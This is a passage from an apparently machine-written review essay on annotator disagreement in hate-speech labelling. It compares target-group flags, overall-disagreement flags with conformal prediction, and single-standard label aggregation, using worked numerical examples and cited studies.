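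They then added features one at a time, keeping those that helped most. With three features (race, opinion about toxic comments, and kinds of social media used), the error was 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographics. They conclude that future studies could ask fewer and less intrusive questions.

The short questionnaire can help predict how someone would rate the joke, but it can't identify which annotators are gay, and the system needs that information to select whose ratings to predict. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that questions correlated with group membership could give partial information, but they warn that such proxies may distort the data.

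The results for single features are also odd. The model that gets only the text has an error of 0.88, and nine of the eleven models that get one extra fact do worse, with errors between 0.92 and 1.0. Extra information should not hurt this much, because a model can learn to ignore a useless sentence. The appendix doesn't explain why it does, but it reports that each category contains 31 annotators on average, with a standard deviation of 142, so some categories must be tiny. That might explain errors on rare categories, but the gender categories are mostly large, and the model given gender is among the worst.

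Failed training seems more likely. Four of the models (gender, LGBT status, views on technology, and social media use) have exactly the same error on all three measures, which suggests they make much the same predictions. The researchers used recommended settings for training and did not search for better ones.

If training did fail, the ranking of features is unreliable. The ranking also fits poorly with the odds that Kumar and colleagues calculated from the same ratings, where LGBTQ+ status made a large difference and belonging to a racial minority a small one. The two analyses could still be compatible, because race could matter a great deal on posts about race and little on average. But a developer shouldn't stop asking about sexual orientation because of this ablation. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) approached the question more directly by building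 a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic trait.

### What the error figures leave out

None of the reported figures measures how well the flag itself works. That would require its precision and recall, which Fleisig and colleagues do not report in the paper or its appendices.

A model with an average error of 0.59 can still produce quite inaccurate flags. As a rough illustration, suppose the errors in predicting the group's average follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the other annotators' mean is known exactly. Take 100 posts, of which ten have a true gap of 1.5 points between the two averages and ninety have no gap. With a one-point threshold, the system would flag seven or eight of the ten (75% recall) and about sixteen of the ninety, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

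The real figures could be better or worse. Some of the 0.59 comes from chance in the one or two ratings that make up the group's average, so the predictions may be closer than 0.59 to the group's general opinion. But if the model underestimates strong dissent, recall would be lower than 75%. The figures also depend heavily on the share of posts with a real gap, and one in ten is only a guess.

The test also doesn't penalize mistakes about the target. It scores predictions for members of the group that GPT-2 named, even if GPT-2 named the wrong group. If the system mistook the joke about gay men for a joke about women, accurate predictions of the women's ratings would still count in its favor. The errors for the target group therefore don't include GPT-2's mistakes in the 42% of lists that are not exactly right.

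The measured error also covers only comments that at least one member of the predicted group had rated, because the prediction has to be compared with a real rating. Predictions are most needed for comments that nobody in the group has rated. The error on those may be similar, but this dataset can't be used to check.

Fleisig and colleagues have one measure that is meant to come closer to the flag's purpose. This "target offense error" is the average error on comments that members of the target group rated at least 1 on average, meaning at least slightly toxic. It falls from 0.96 for the baseline to 0.80 for the best model. They conclude from this that the model accurately predicts the group's ratings in the key cases.

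"Accurately" overstates the result, because the error of 0.80 is larger than the 0.59 for the group's average across all comments. The measure also doesn't measure disagreement with the majority, since it includes comments that everyone finds offensive, where no flag is necessary. It leaves out every comment that the target group considers harmless, such as the one about fearing for gay family members, so a model could wrongly predict offence at such comments and still have a low target offense error.

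A better test would take comments with several ratings from inside and outside the target group, compute the actual gaps between the two groups' ratings, and count how many gaps the system finds and how many it reports falsely. Fleisig's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, reprints the model and its main results without adding such a test. It still lists sending moderation decisions to experts in particular areas among the uses "yet to be explored".

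### Letting a person choose the panel

The year before Fleisig and colleagues published their model, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used the same comments for a system in which a person decides whose ratings to predict. A developer or moderator specifies a jury, usually of twelve, by giving each seat characteristics such as "Black woman" or "conservative". The system draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate the post, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. It also shows how much the juries differed and how typical each juror is of their group.

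The jury's verdict replaces the majority label, which a target-group flag does not do, so the make-up of the jury matters a great deal. Suppose the system predicts 3 for every gay juror and 0.25 for everyone else, and an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. With three gay jurors out of twelve, the joke averages 0.94 and stays up. With four, it averages 1.17 and counts as toxic. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

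The system predicts individual ratings by combining a language model with the kind of software that recommends films. That software learns a viewer's tastes from their past ratings and those of similar viewers, and the system learns how annotators rate in the same way. The average error for one person's rating was 0.90 for a text-only baseline, 0.81 when the system used only the annotators' groups, and 0.61 when it also modeled them as individuals. For Black annotators, for whom the baseline was least accurate, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

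Fleisig and colleagues compared their model with jury learning, giving both the same information. With text and demographics only, their model did slightly better, with an error of 0.77 against 0.81. When both models also received a code identifying each annotator, their model had an error of 0.80 and jury learning 0.61. A developer who can link each annotator's ratings would therefore do better with jury learning, at least for predicting the ratings of annotators already in the pool.

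Gordon and colleagues also tested predictions for whole panels. For comments in the dataset with ten ratings, they treated each set of ten annotators as a jury. Across 550 such juries, the model's error in predicting the average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. The result is encouraging for predicting panels, but these juries were made up of whoever happened to rate the comment, not people chosen from the target group.

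They then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for a fictional platform, and could analyse the choices of 16. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset and 31.5 times as many nonbinary members. Ten of the moderators mentioned prioritising groups that the sample comments targeted. These juries changed about 14% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that were already more contentious. They didn't try to determine whether the new decisions were better.

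Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for automating the choice of panel. The person choosing may not recognise whom a post targets, and may also favour a panel that shares their own views. The first reason matters more for the joke, because a moderator who misses the allusion to gay people has no reason to put gay jurors on the panel. It is also impractical for a person to pick a new jury for every post on a large platform. Gordon and colleagues suggest using rules instead, such as reserving six seats for women whenever a tweet contains "#metoo", but a keyword rule would also miss the allusion.

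Automating the choice of groups makes it less accountable. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that the people affected can object to it. In the automated system, the choice depends on a list of groups that GPT-2 generates separately for each post, and that list is not exactly right for about four in ten posts. The list is short and in plain English, so a moderator could correct it before the system predicts any ratings, which would catch obvious mistakes such as listing "women" as the target of a joke about gay men. Neither study tried this.

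## The case for flagging any strong disagreement, whoever disagrees

An overall-disagreement flag uses only the spread of the ratings, so it does not require guessing whom a post targets or which annotators belong to that group, as a target-group flag does. It can work for a post about Muslims even if nobody asked the annotators about their religion, and for a post whose target the software failed to identify.

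On this view, a strong split among annotators is enough reason to flag a post, whoever is on each side. When half of the annotators call a post toxic and half don't, a classifier that confidently gives either answer hides the dispute, and someone who knows the platform's policy should decide. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, defend this approach and give two practical reasons for leaving out annotators' identities. Personal data about annotators is sensitive and often unavailable, and people with the same demographic traits may still judge posts differently.

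### Classifiers do worst on disputed posts

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers on HateXplain, all starting from BERT, an older language model, but using different versions of the labels. They compared the classifiers' accuracy on posts where all three annotators had agreed and posts where they had not.

The first model learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, which keep the proportions of the vote. If two annotators choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the majority label is "hate speech", but the soft label is 67% hate speech and 33% offensive, and training pushes the model to reproduce those proportions. The third made a separate prediction for each of 106 annotators and averaged the predictions.

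| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy. Modelling each annotator widened the gap and cut accuracy from 45% to 25% on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", but it also made the classifier less confident when it was wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues note that averaging the 106 predictions may have hidden minority views that the model had learned.

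Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, also found little benefit from soft labels when they combined HateXplain with a second dataset. The labels slightly improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, but the model stayed highly confident about many disputed posts. Khurana and colleagues think that three to five annotators per post are too few to teach a model how a crowd would divide. Calibration is also hard to define for disputed posts. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that the standard measure fails when annotators genuinely disagree, because it needs one correct label to check against.

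Part of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable. If 60% of possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, panels of three that disagree will label it "hateful" by majority only 60% of the time. A classifier given these proportions that always chose the more popular label would still be marked wrong the other 40% of the time. The low accuracy is therefore better evidence of unreliable labels than of bad classifiers. This strengthens the case for a flag, because training can't fix a label that depends on which three people rated the post.

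Many of the disputes are about severity. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" votes. Annotators disagreed on 68% of the posts labelled "offensive", compared with 51% of those labelled "hate speech" and 36% of those labelled "normal". The distinction between "hate speech" and "offensive" matters most on a platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive posts.

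If annotators disagreed because they had misread the posts, pairs who chose different labels should have highlighted fewer of the same words than pairs who chose the same label. Muhumuza and colleagues measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of words both annotators had highlighted by the number at least one had. The average was 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, a difference that is not statistically significant.

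This makes inattention an unlikely explanation for most of the splits, but some annotators may have lacked relevant knowledge. Two people can highlight the same word when only one of them knows it is a slur. With three annotators per post, any single 2–1 split could still be a slip.

### Predicting a split from the text

A platform needs to flag new posts that no annotator has rated, so it has to predict disagreement. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) do this by predicting each annotator's vote. They used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators labelled posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not, with about three per post.

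Their model has a shared part, which turns a post into a list of numbers representing its content, and 18 small output layers, one per annotator. During training, each layer learns only from the posts its annotator rated, while the shared part learns from all of them. For a new post, the model predicts 18 votes. The majority vote becomes the label, and the variance of the votes measures uncertainty. For yes-or-no votes, the variance is the share voting "hate" times the share voting "not hate". It is 0 if all 18 agree, 0.05 if one dissents, and 0.25 if they split evenly.

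This approach requires knowing which labels came from the same person, but not who the annotators are. With majority labels, two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people rated them, even if each annotator treats the phrase consistently. Avoiding this inconsistency may be why the model matched the majority labels slightly better than a model trained on them directly (an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3).

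The average variance was 0.049 when the model's label matched the majority's and 0.170 when it didn't, or about one and four dissenting votes among the 18 predicted. Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with high variance to a moderator. One such post read "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" Every annotator who rated it had called it hate speech, but only eight of the 18 predicted votes did, so the model got the label wrong. A flag based on variance would have caught the error. High predicted variance can therefore come from the model's uncertainty as well as from disagreement among annotators.

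Predicting disagreement may not require separate predictions for each annotator. Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly from the text. Its predictions correlated with the actual disagreement at 0.47, about as well as the variance of the predicted votes did. This approach is also more practical for large datasets, where thousands of people may have rated only a few posts each.

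Prediction works less well for the sharpest disputes. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models on three datasets, including the comments that Kumar and colleagues collected. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was between about 0.3 and 0.45, and it was lowest on those comments. They also tried to predict whether annotators fall into two opposed camps, using this index:

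opposition = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

The index is 1 when half the annotators choose the low end of the scale and half the high end. The joke about gay people, with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3, scores 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. For posts with an index close to 1, the models predicted only about 0.4, so their predictions did not distinguish an even split from one like the joke's. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that such posts are rare in the training data and that a few careless ratings can inflate the index. They also suggest that some opposition comes from annotators' politics and personal experience, which a model can't learn from the text alone.

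### A classifier that also predicts disagreement

Villate-Castillo and colleagues built the most complete version of an overall-disagreement flag. Their model reads a comment and gives two answers: whether most annotators would call it toxic, and how much they would disagree. If a is the share of annotators who call the comment toxic, the disagreement score is

d = 1 − 2|a − 0.5|

The score d is twice the share of annotators in the minority, so it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the annotators split evenly. If seven out of ten say "toxic", a is 0.7 and d is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If three out of ten do, d is also 0.6, because d doesn't depend on which side is larger.

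A meaningful score requires many ratings per comment. With three annotators, d can only be 0 or 0.67, so any threshold between those values would flag every disputed post in HateXplain, which is nearly half of the dataset. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per item. They settled for ten or more and used a dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit, in which 8,899 annotators rated about 2 million comments posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. About 388,000 of the comments had enough ratings.

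These comments are more contentious than the rest. About 39% of them are toxic according to the majority, compared with 8% in the full dataset, and most have a disagreement score between 0.4 and 0.8. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the system on a more realistic mix of comments.

### Conformal prediction

The model's raw outputs don't reveal how far to trust them. A classifier may give "toxic" a score of 0.8 and still be wrong on far more than a fifth of such comments. Villate-Castillo and colleagues deal with this through conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to decide how many answers it should leave open. In its basic form, it has four steps:

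1. Set aside some labelled comments that the model didn't train on.
2. For each one, take the score that the model gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. The result is small if the model was confidently right and large if it was confidently wrong.
3. Find the cutoff that about 90% of these results fall below. With 99 comments, it is the 90th smallest result.
4. For a new comment, keep every label for which 1 minus the score is no greater than the cutoff.

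If the cutoff is 0.65, a label needs a score of at least 0.35 to remain. If the model gives "toxic" 0.9 and "not toxic" 0.1, only "toxic" remains. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, both remain, so neither can be ruled out at this level of reliability.

The method guarantees that the remaining labels include the correct one for at least 90% of new comments on average, however poor the model is, though a poor model leaves both labels open more often. The guarantee requires that new comments resemble those set aside in the first step, which is doubtful when slang and news change. It also holds only on average, so the error rate could be much higher for comments about a particular group.

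"Correct" here means the majority label. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) warns that using voted labels can severely underestimate uncertainty. In a case study on diagnosing skin conditions, the sets of answers fell 10% short of the intended coverage when the researchers checked them against the experts' own labels instead of the vote.

The same method gives a range for the disagreement score. The researchers measure how far the model's predictions were from the actual scores on the comments set aside, find the distance that 90% of those predictions fell within, and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction. The ranges were about 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. A comment with a predicted score of 0.6 would have a range from 0.28 to 0.92, which covers mild dissent through to an almost even split.

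The system sends a comment to a human moderator in either of two cases:

- Both "toxic" and "not toxic" remain after conformal prediction.
- The upper end of the range for the disagreement score exceeds a threshold that the moderators choose.

### What the review system achieved

For the first condition, Villate-Castillo and colleagues counted how many comments the classifier would have got wrong among those with both labels left open. They adapted this measure of precision from *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which found that sending moderators the comments a model was least certain about worked better than sending those with particular toxicity scores. For the second condition, they measured recall, the share of truly contentious comments that the system flagged. Their overall review score combines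 the two measures as an ordinary F1 does.

With the basic form of conformal prediction, precision was 41% to 42%, so the classifier was right about nearly six in ten of the comments it was unsure of. Recall was 85% in most of the tests because the researchers set the threshold to achieve it. At that threshold, even the best of these versions wrongly flagged about 56% of the comments that were not contentious.

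The overall score doesn't count those false alarms, because its precision covers only the first condition. Some versions of the model had the highest overall score in the study, 0.58, while flagging 80% of the uncontentious comments. Another version had the same score but flagged 43%, a difference moderators would notice at once.

Training one model to predict both toxicity and disagreement helped only slightly. The F1 for detecting toxicity rose from 71.6 to 72.5 at best, and a typical overall review score was 0.553, compared with 0.551 for two separate models. These differences could easily be due to chance in training. Predicting disagreement made a larger difference than using a single model for both tasks, because the classifier's uncertainty about its own label could identify at most about 45% of the contentious comments. A classifier can predict the majority label with high confidence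 even when a large minority of annotators disagree with it.

### Using language models as the panel

A newer approach replaces annotators with a panel of prompted language models. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) prompted GPT-5.4-Nano to act as five "agents", focused respectively on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification. A second program then measured how similar the justifications were.

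Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in posts where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. They think this pattern may indicate a conflict of values, since the agents seem to interpret the post the same way. In a test on 1,000 posts, human annotators disagreed most about the posts with this pattern.

The researchers then tried to identify the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen post from this quarter ranks above one from the rest. Guessing would give 50%. Combining votes and reasons gave 72%, compared with 66% for votes alone. Three language models gave similar results, but the advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions.

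Fewer than four of the five agents agreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so their disagreement was not a very selective signal. Wawer and Chudziak also suggest automating decisions when the agents agree for similar reasons, yet human disagreement was higher on those posts than on posts where the agents agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 of them, so this may be due to chance. All five agents also use the same model, so if it doesn't recognise an allusion, changing their instructions will probably not help.

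### The lone dissenter

A flag for overall disagreement picks out posts where a large minority of annotators dissents, but the target group is often only a small minority of the annotators. In the table below, ten annotators, one of whom is gay, vote on posts about gay people. The gap is the gay annotator's vote (1 for "toxic", 0 for "not toxic") minus the share of the other nine who vote "toxic".

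| Votes for "toxic" | Gay annotator's vote | Disagreement score d | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | toxic | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 10 | toxic | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 1 of 10 | toxic | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 10 | not toxic | 0.2 | −0.11 |

If both flags have a threshold of 0.5, only the overall-disagreement flag marks the first post, and both mark the second. The third post has the largest possible gap, but the overall-disagreement flag doesn't mark it and can't distinguish it from the fourth, where the lone "toxic" vote came from someone else.

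The problem remains even if all the gay annotators agree with each other. Since d is twice the minority's share, a group that makes up 9% of a large panel and dissents unanimously produces a score of only 0.18. To reach 0.5 without support from others, the group would have to make up a quarter of the panel.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the third post, but it would also flag any other post on which even one of ten annotators dissents. If each annotator independently clicks the wrong label 5% of the time, it would flag 40% of the posts on which all ten actually agree.

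Villate-Castillo and colleagues' other condition is unlikely to help. A classifier that has seen many posts like the third one, all with the majority label "not toxic", will probably be confident that the next one isn't toxic either. It will be right by the standard of the majority label, so conformal prediction will leave only that label open. Davani and colleagues' variance has the same weakness if only one of their 18 annotators recognises a slur.

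The overall-disagreement flag does better when annotators outside the target group share its knowledge or sympathise with it. If three straight annotators also recognise the slur in the third post, d rises to 0.8. The flag can also catch posts that a target-group flag would miss, such as the first one in the table, where three of the straight annotators dissent and the gay annotator sides with the majority. A platform could use both flags, but it would have more posts to review.

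Identity may be useful even for predicting how large a split will be. In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) trained a language model to predict disagreement in five datasets on subjective questions, and found that knowing the annotators' gender, ethnicity and education improved the predictions. They then replaced the real annotators' descriptions with 28 invented combinations of gender and ethnicity. They attribute the disagreement to the text if the prediction stays about the same across these combinations, and to who was on the panel if it changes a lot. By that reasoning, the joke may get a low disagreement score only because the panel had too few gay annotators.

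## The case for one standard of hate speech, applied to everyone

Some researchers hold that a written rule or a social norm defines hate speech, and that people's reactions to a post can't change whether it qualifies. On this view, the joke about gay people either is hate speech or isn't, whatever the five annotators felt about it. Their ratings are attempts to find the right answer, so when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

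Although a single standard seems to leave no reason to single out the target group's ratings, some of its defenders conclude that the group's dissent deserves more attention than other dissent, because they think outsiders make more of the labeling mistakes.

### When voting removes mistakes

If every post has a correct label, the practical case for voting is that mistakes cancel out. Suppose five annotators apply a rule and each mislabels 20% of posts, independently of the others. The majority will then be wrong on only 5.8% of posts.

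Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when no other way of combining the votes would do better. For a yes-or-no label, and annotators who share an error rate e below one half, a simple majority is optimal only if

e < share of posts that are hateful < 1 − e

If annotators err 20% of the time, the majority label is always the best guess only when hateful posts make up between 20% and 80% of the data. Research datasets may meet this condition, because their builders often search for posts with suspicious keywords, but ordinary feeds do not. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, a three-to-two vote for "hateful" would be right only about 1% of the time, and a unanimous vote about 75% of the time. Real annotators make far fewer mistakes on plainly harmless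 tweets, but the majority is still not always the best guide when hate is rare.

Annotators also differ in accuracy. In simulations with independent votes, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that giving more weight to more accurate judges improved on a simple majority. However, it is hard to identify those judges when nobody has the correct answers.

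### How a consistent dissenter comes to look unreliable

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a solution for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their model estimates the true category of each item, how common each category is, and how often each annotator gives each answer to items of each category. It can do so in four steps:

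1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority's.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these labels to estimate that person's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The result can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Category 1 makes up only 20% of the items, and the first two annotators often choose it by mistake. Multiplying each category's frequency by the chance of each annotator's answer gives:

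- Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although it lost the vote.

In principle, the model could let a knowledgeable dissenter's label prevail in the same way, but it has to estimate the dissenter's accuracy from agreement with the other annotators. Suppose the five annotators label 100 jokes about gay people. They all call 35 of them offensive and 35 harmless. The other 30 contain coded slurs that only the gay annotator recognises. By majority vote, 65 jokes are harmless, and he has called 30 of those (46%) offensive. The other four match the majority every time, so they appear to make no mistakes. Their votes therefore outweigh his on all 30 jokes, which stay labelled harmless.

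The ratings would also fit the opposite explanation, that he is right and the other four missed the same 30 slurs. But the model assumes that annotators err independently, which makes it far less likely that four people made the same 30 mistakes than that one person did. In the final estimates, he calls nearly half of all harmless jokes offensive, and a company that screened annotators this way might stop hiring him.

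In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the share of items that divided the groups rose, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three other methods kept recovering the majority's labels but got worse at recovering the minority's. Their own model estimates a separate correct label for each group. But under a single standard, two groups that disagree about an item can't both be right. The simulations are good evidence that the other methods hide the views of a consistent minority, but they can't show whether a real minority is right.

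### What disagreement means under a written rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset builders should decide in advance whether they want annotators' opinions. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines. If they disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, so disagreement can reflect either a real difference of belief or a mistake. The two are hard to tell apart without a correct label.

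To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table gives their agreement, including Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
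| The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference. Annotators given only a short definition seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. Wang and colleagues found that 23 of their 135 datasets report no definition. If the target group disagrees with the majority in such a dataset, nobody can tell whether annotators misapplied a rule or had different opinions.

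Even so, all 20 annotators with guidelines could have missed the same allusion. Passonneau and Carpenter write that in agreement statistics "two wrongs make a right", because annotators who make the same mistake still count as agreeing.

Agreement was also lower in a much larger prescriptive project, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, in which trained native speakers applied Twitter's policy to 540,000 tweets. Kappa was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. These figures are not fully comparable with the 0.78, because these annotators had three categories and kappa tends to fall when one category dominates. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time would have a kappa of 0.64 if half the posts were hateful, but only 0.25 if 5% were.

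In this project, the study's first author reviewed any tweet that one of its three annotators called hateful, even if the other two disagreed. The joke would have been reviewed if the gay annotator had been one of the three and had called it hateful. However, an annotator could not trigger a review by calling a tweet harmless.

People may not apply a rule mechanically even when they understand it. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), 20 people checked each of 2,000 online comments for three features, such as obscene language. Another 20 saw a rule against those features and judged whether each comment broke it. The second group found fewer violations than the first group's answers implied, though the two methods should give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for comments, and 15 to 20 points in similar tests with school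 meals and pets.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation could harm someone. An in-group annotator might worry more about the harm of missing a violation. The gay annotator and the other four could then agree on what the joke means and what the rule forbids, but still label the joke differently. The finding is also a reason for caution about methods like *xList-Hate* (2026), which break hate speech down into explicit criteria. A checklist makes the standard easier to inspect, but may produce somewhat stricter decisions than people would reach by judging the rule directly. *xList-Hate* also cites evidence that changing the parts of a definition can substantially change a language model's predictions.

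### Separating hate from offence

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, defend a common standard that doesn't depend on a platform's rule. They are concerned with "isms" such as sexism, racism and homophobia, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Isms rely on stereotypes, which are beliefs about what a group is like or how it ought to be.
2. People form stereotypes collectively, so researchers can observe and catalogue the stereotypes of a particular culture.
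3. Whether a statement is hate speech depends on whether it contains such a stereotype, given the culture and period in which someone makes it.
4. Offence is one person's outrage or disgust, and depends on what matters to that person. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at someone burning the US flag.
5. So the offence a reader takes does not decide whether a statement is hate speech.

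A statement can be hateful without seeming offensive. "Women need to be protected" may sound kind, but it implies that women are inferior. The stereotype of Asians as high achievers sounds like praise, but people also use it to portray Asians as lacking social skills. Conversely, swearing at a referee may offend many people without attacking any group.

This distinction may explain some of the disputes in HateXplain, whose annotators had to label each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". A post that contains a stereotype but upsets nobody doesn't clearly fit any of these labels. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling hate and offence separately. Two annotators could then agree that the joke contains a stereotype while disagreeing about how offensive it is.

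The weakest part of the argument is its use of stereotypes as the test for hate speech. A plain threat to attack gay people contains no stereotype, but almost any policy would count it as hate speech. Sarcasm aimed at a bigot may repeat a stereotype to mock it. A workable standard also needs to account for what the speaker is using the words to do.

### Why Cercas Curry and colleagues still side with the target group

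If there is a fact about whether a post is homophobic, some people can be better than others at recognising it. Cercas Curry and colleagues use standpoint theory to argue that annotators are largely competent only within their own lived experience, whatever their training. They therefore attribute the gap between the gay annotator and the other four to a difference in ability. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), by contrast, takes the perspectivist view and doesn't treat dissenting annotations as errors.

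Cercas Curry and colleagues reject giving all annotators equal weight, but they support acting on dissent from the target group. They write that it "matters" when a minority with the relevant experience disagrees with a majority without it.

Their evidence for a difference in competence is thin. They cite Larimore and colleagues' comparison of racism ratings as evidence that white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But the gap alone doesn't show whose labels were right, as was also true with Waseem's activists. Their claim about training also goes further than Harding's version of standpoint theory, in which outsiders can learn to see what insiders see.

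The claim that stereotypes are common knowledge is also in tension with the claim that outsiders fail to recognise them. If the joke depends on a familiar stereotype, the straight annotators probably noticed it too. Another explanation, from Cercas Curry and colleagues, is that people don't like to call a statement homophobic if they agree with it, because that would make them homophobic. If so, the gay annotator is less reluctant to apply the label rather than better informed. Competence is a better explanation when the joke depends on a coded term or a stereotype that sounds like a compliment.

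Even if Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, their argument doesn't support using every kind of in-group rating. Fleisig and colleagues' model predicts personal reactions to a comment, which are closer to offence than to hate. A flag based on Cercas Curry and colleagues' view would require asking annotators whether a joke contains a stereotype.

They also want annotators to be able to say they lack the experience to label a post. If three of the four straight annotators did so, the vote on the joke would be tied at one to one, and there would be no majority label.

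### Who writes the standard

A single standard applies even to people who had no say in writing it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that if marginalised people take no part, those who choose which belief to put into the guidelines can disregard minority beliefs. They see an advantage in making the choice visible, because people can then challenge it. Written rules also change. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have both revised their policies on transphobic speech, so the correct label for a post about trans people can change even if the post and its readers have not.

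A platform's rule may also conflict with the social norm that Cercas Curry and colleagues have in mind. "Women need to be protected" would probably be sexist under the norm but "neutral" under Twitter's policy, because it is neither a direct attack nor a call for violence. Cercas Curry and colleagues soften the conflict by separating whether a statement is discriminatory from whether a platform should remove it, so a platform could record that the statement is sexist and still leave it up.

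Both kinds of standard leave some cases unclear. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines have gaps that annotators must fill with their own judgement. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that norms are unclear in borderline cases, that datasets often concentrate on those cases, and that finding the border takes "an ongoing negotiation with the communities in question".

This is a large concession, because if people are still negotiating whether jokes like this one are acceptable, the majority hasn't missed a settled fact. Being better at spotting stereotypes doesn't settle who should decide. The target group's claim then rests more on the normative argument that the people affected should have a say.

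### Using disagreement to check the rule

Some prescriptive projects already use disagreement to find faults in their guidelines. For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of posts labelled for gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss their disagreements. The meetings exposed problems with the guidelines, so the researchers revised them and had the earlier posts labelled again. This seems uncommon. Wang and colleagues found that 24 of their 135 datasets used such meetings, and only ten explicitly mentioned refining the guidelines afterwards.

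A target-group flag could help a team choose which disagreements to discuss. For instance, if many flagged posts contain the same coded term, the guidelines probably need to explain it.

A flag based only on how annotators apply the rule can't detect that a clear rule is too narrow. Suppose the policy forbids only direct attacks, and five annotators, one of them gay, label a joke that degrades gay people without directly attacking anyone. If they follow the policy, all five will label it "allowed", and there will be no disagreement to flag. Finding this problem requires also asking gay annotators for their own judgement of the joke.

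| Majority, applying the rule | Gay annotators, applying the rule | Gay annotators' own judgement | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Forbidden | Degrading | Whether the label is wrong or the rule unclear |
| Allowed | Allowed | Degrading | Whether the rule is too narrow |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Harmless | Whether the rule is too broad |

A rule that bans a slur without exempting people who have reclaimed it could produce the last pattern. The same annotators may be able to answer both questions. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between judgements of a violation that people made before and after assessing the facts, although they did not test personal feelings.

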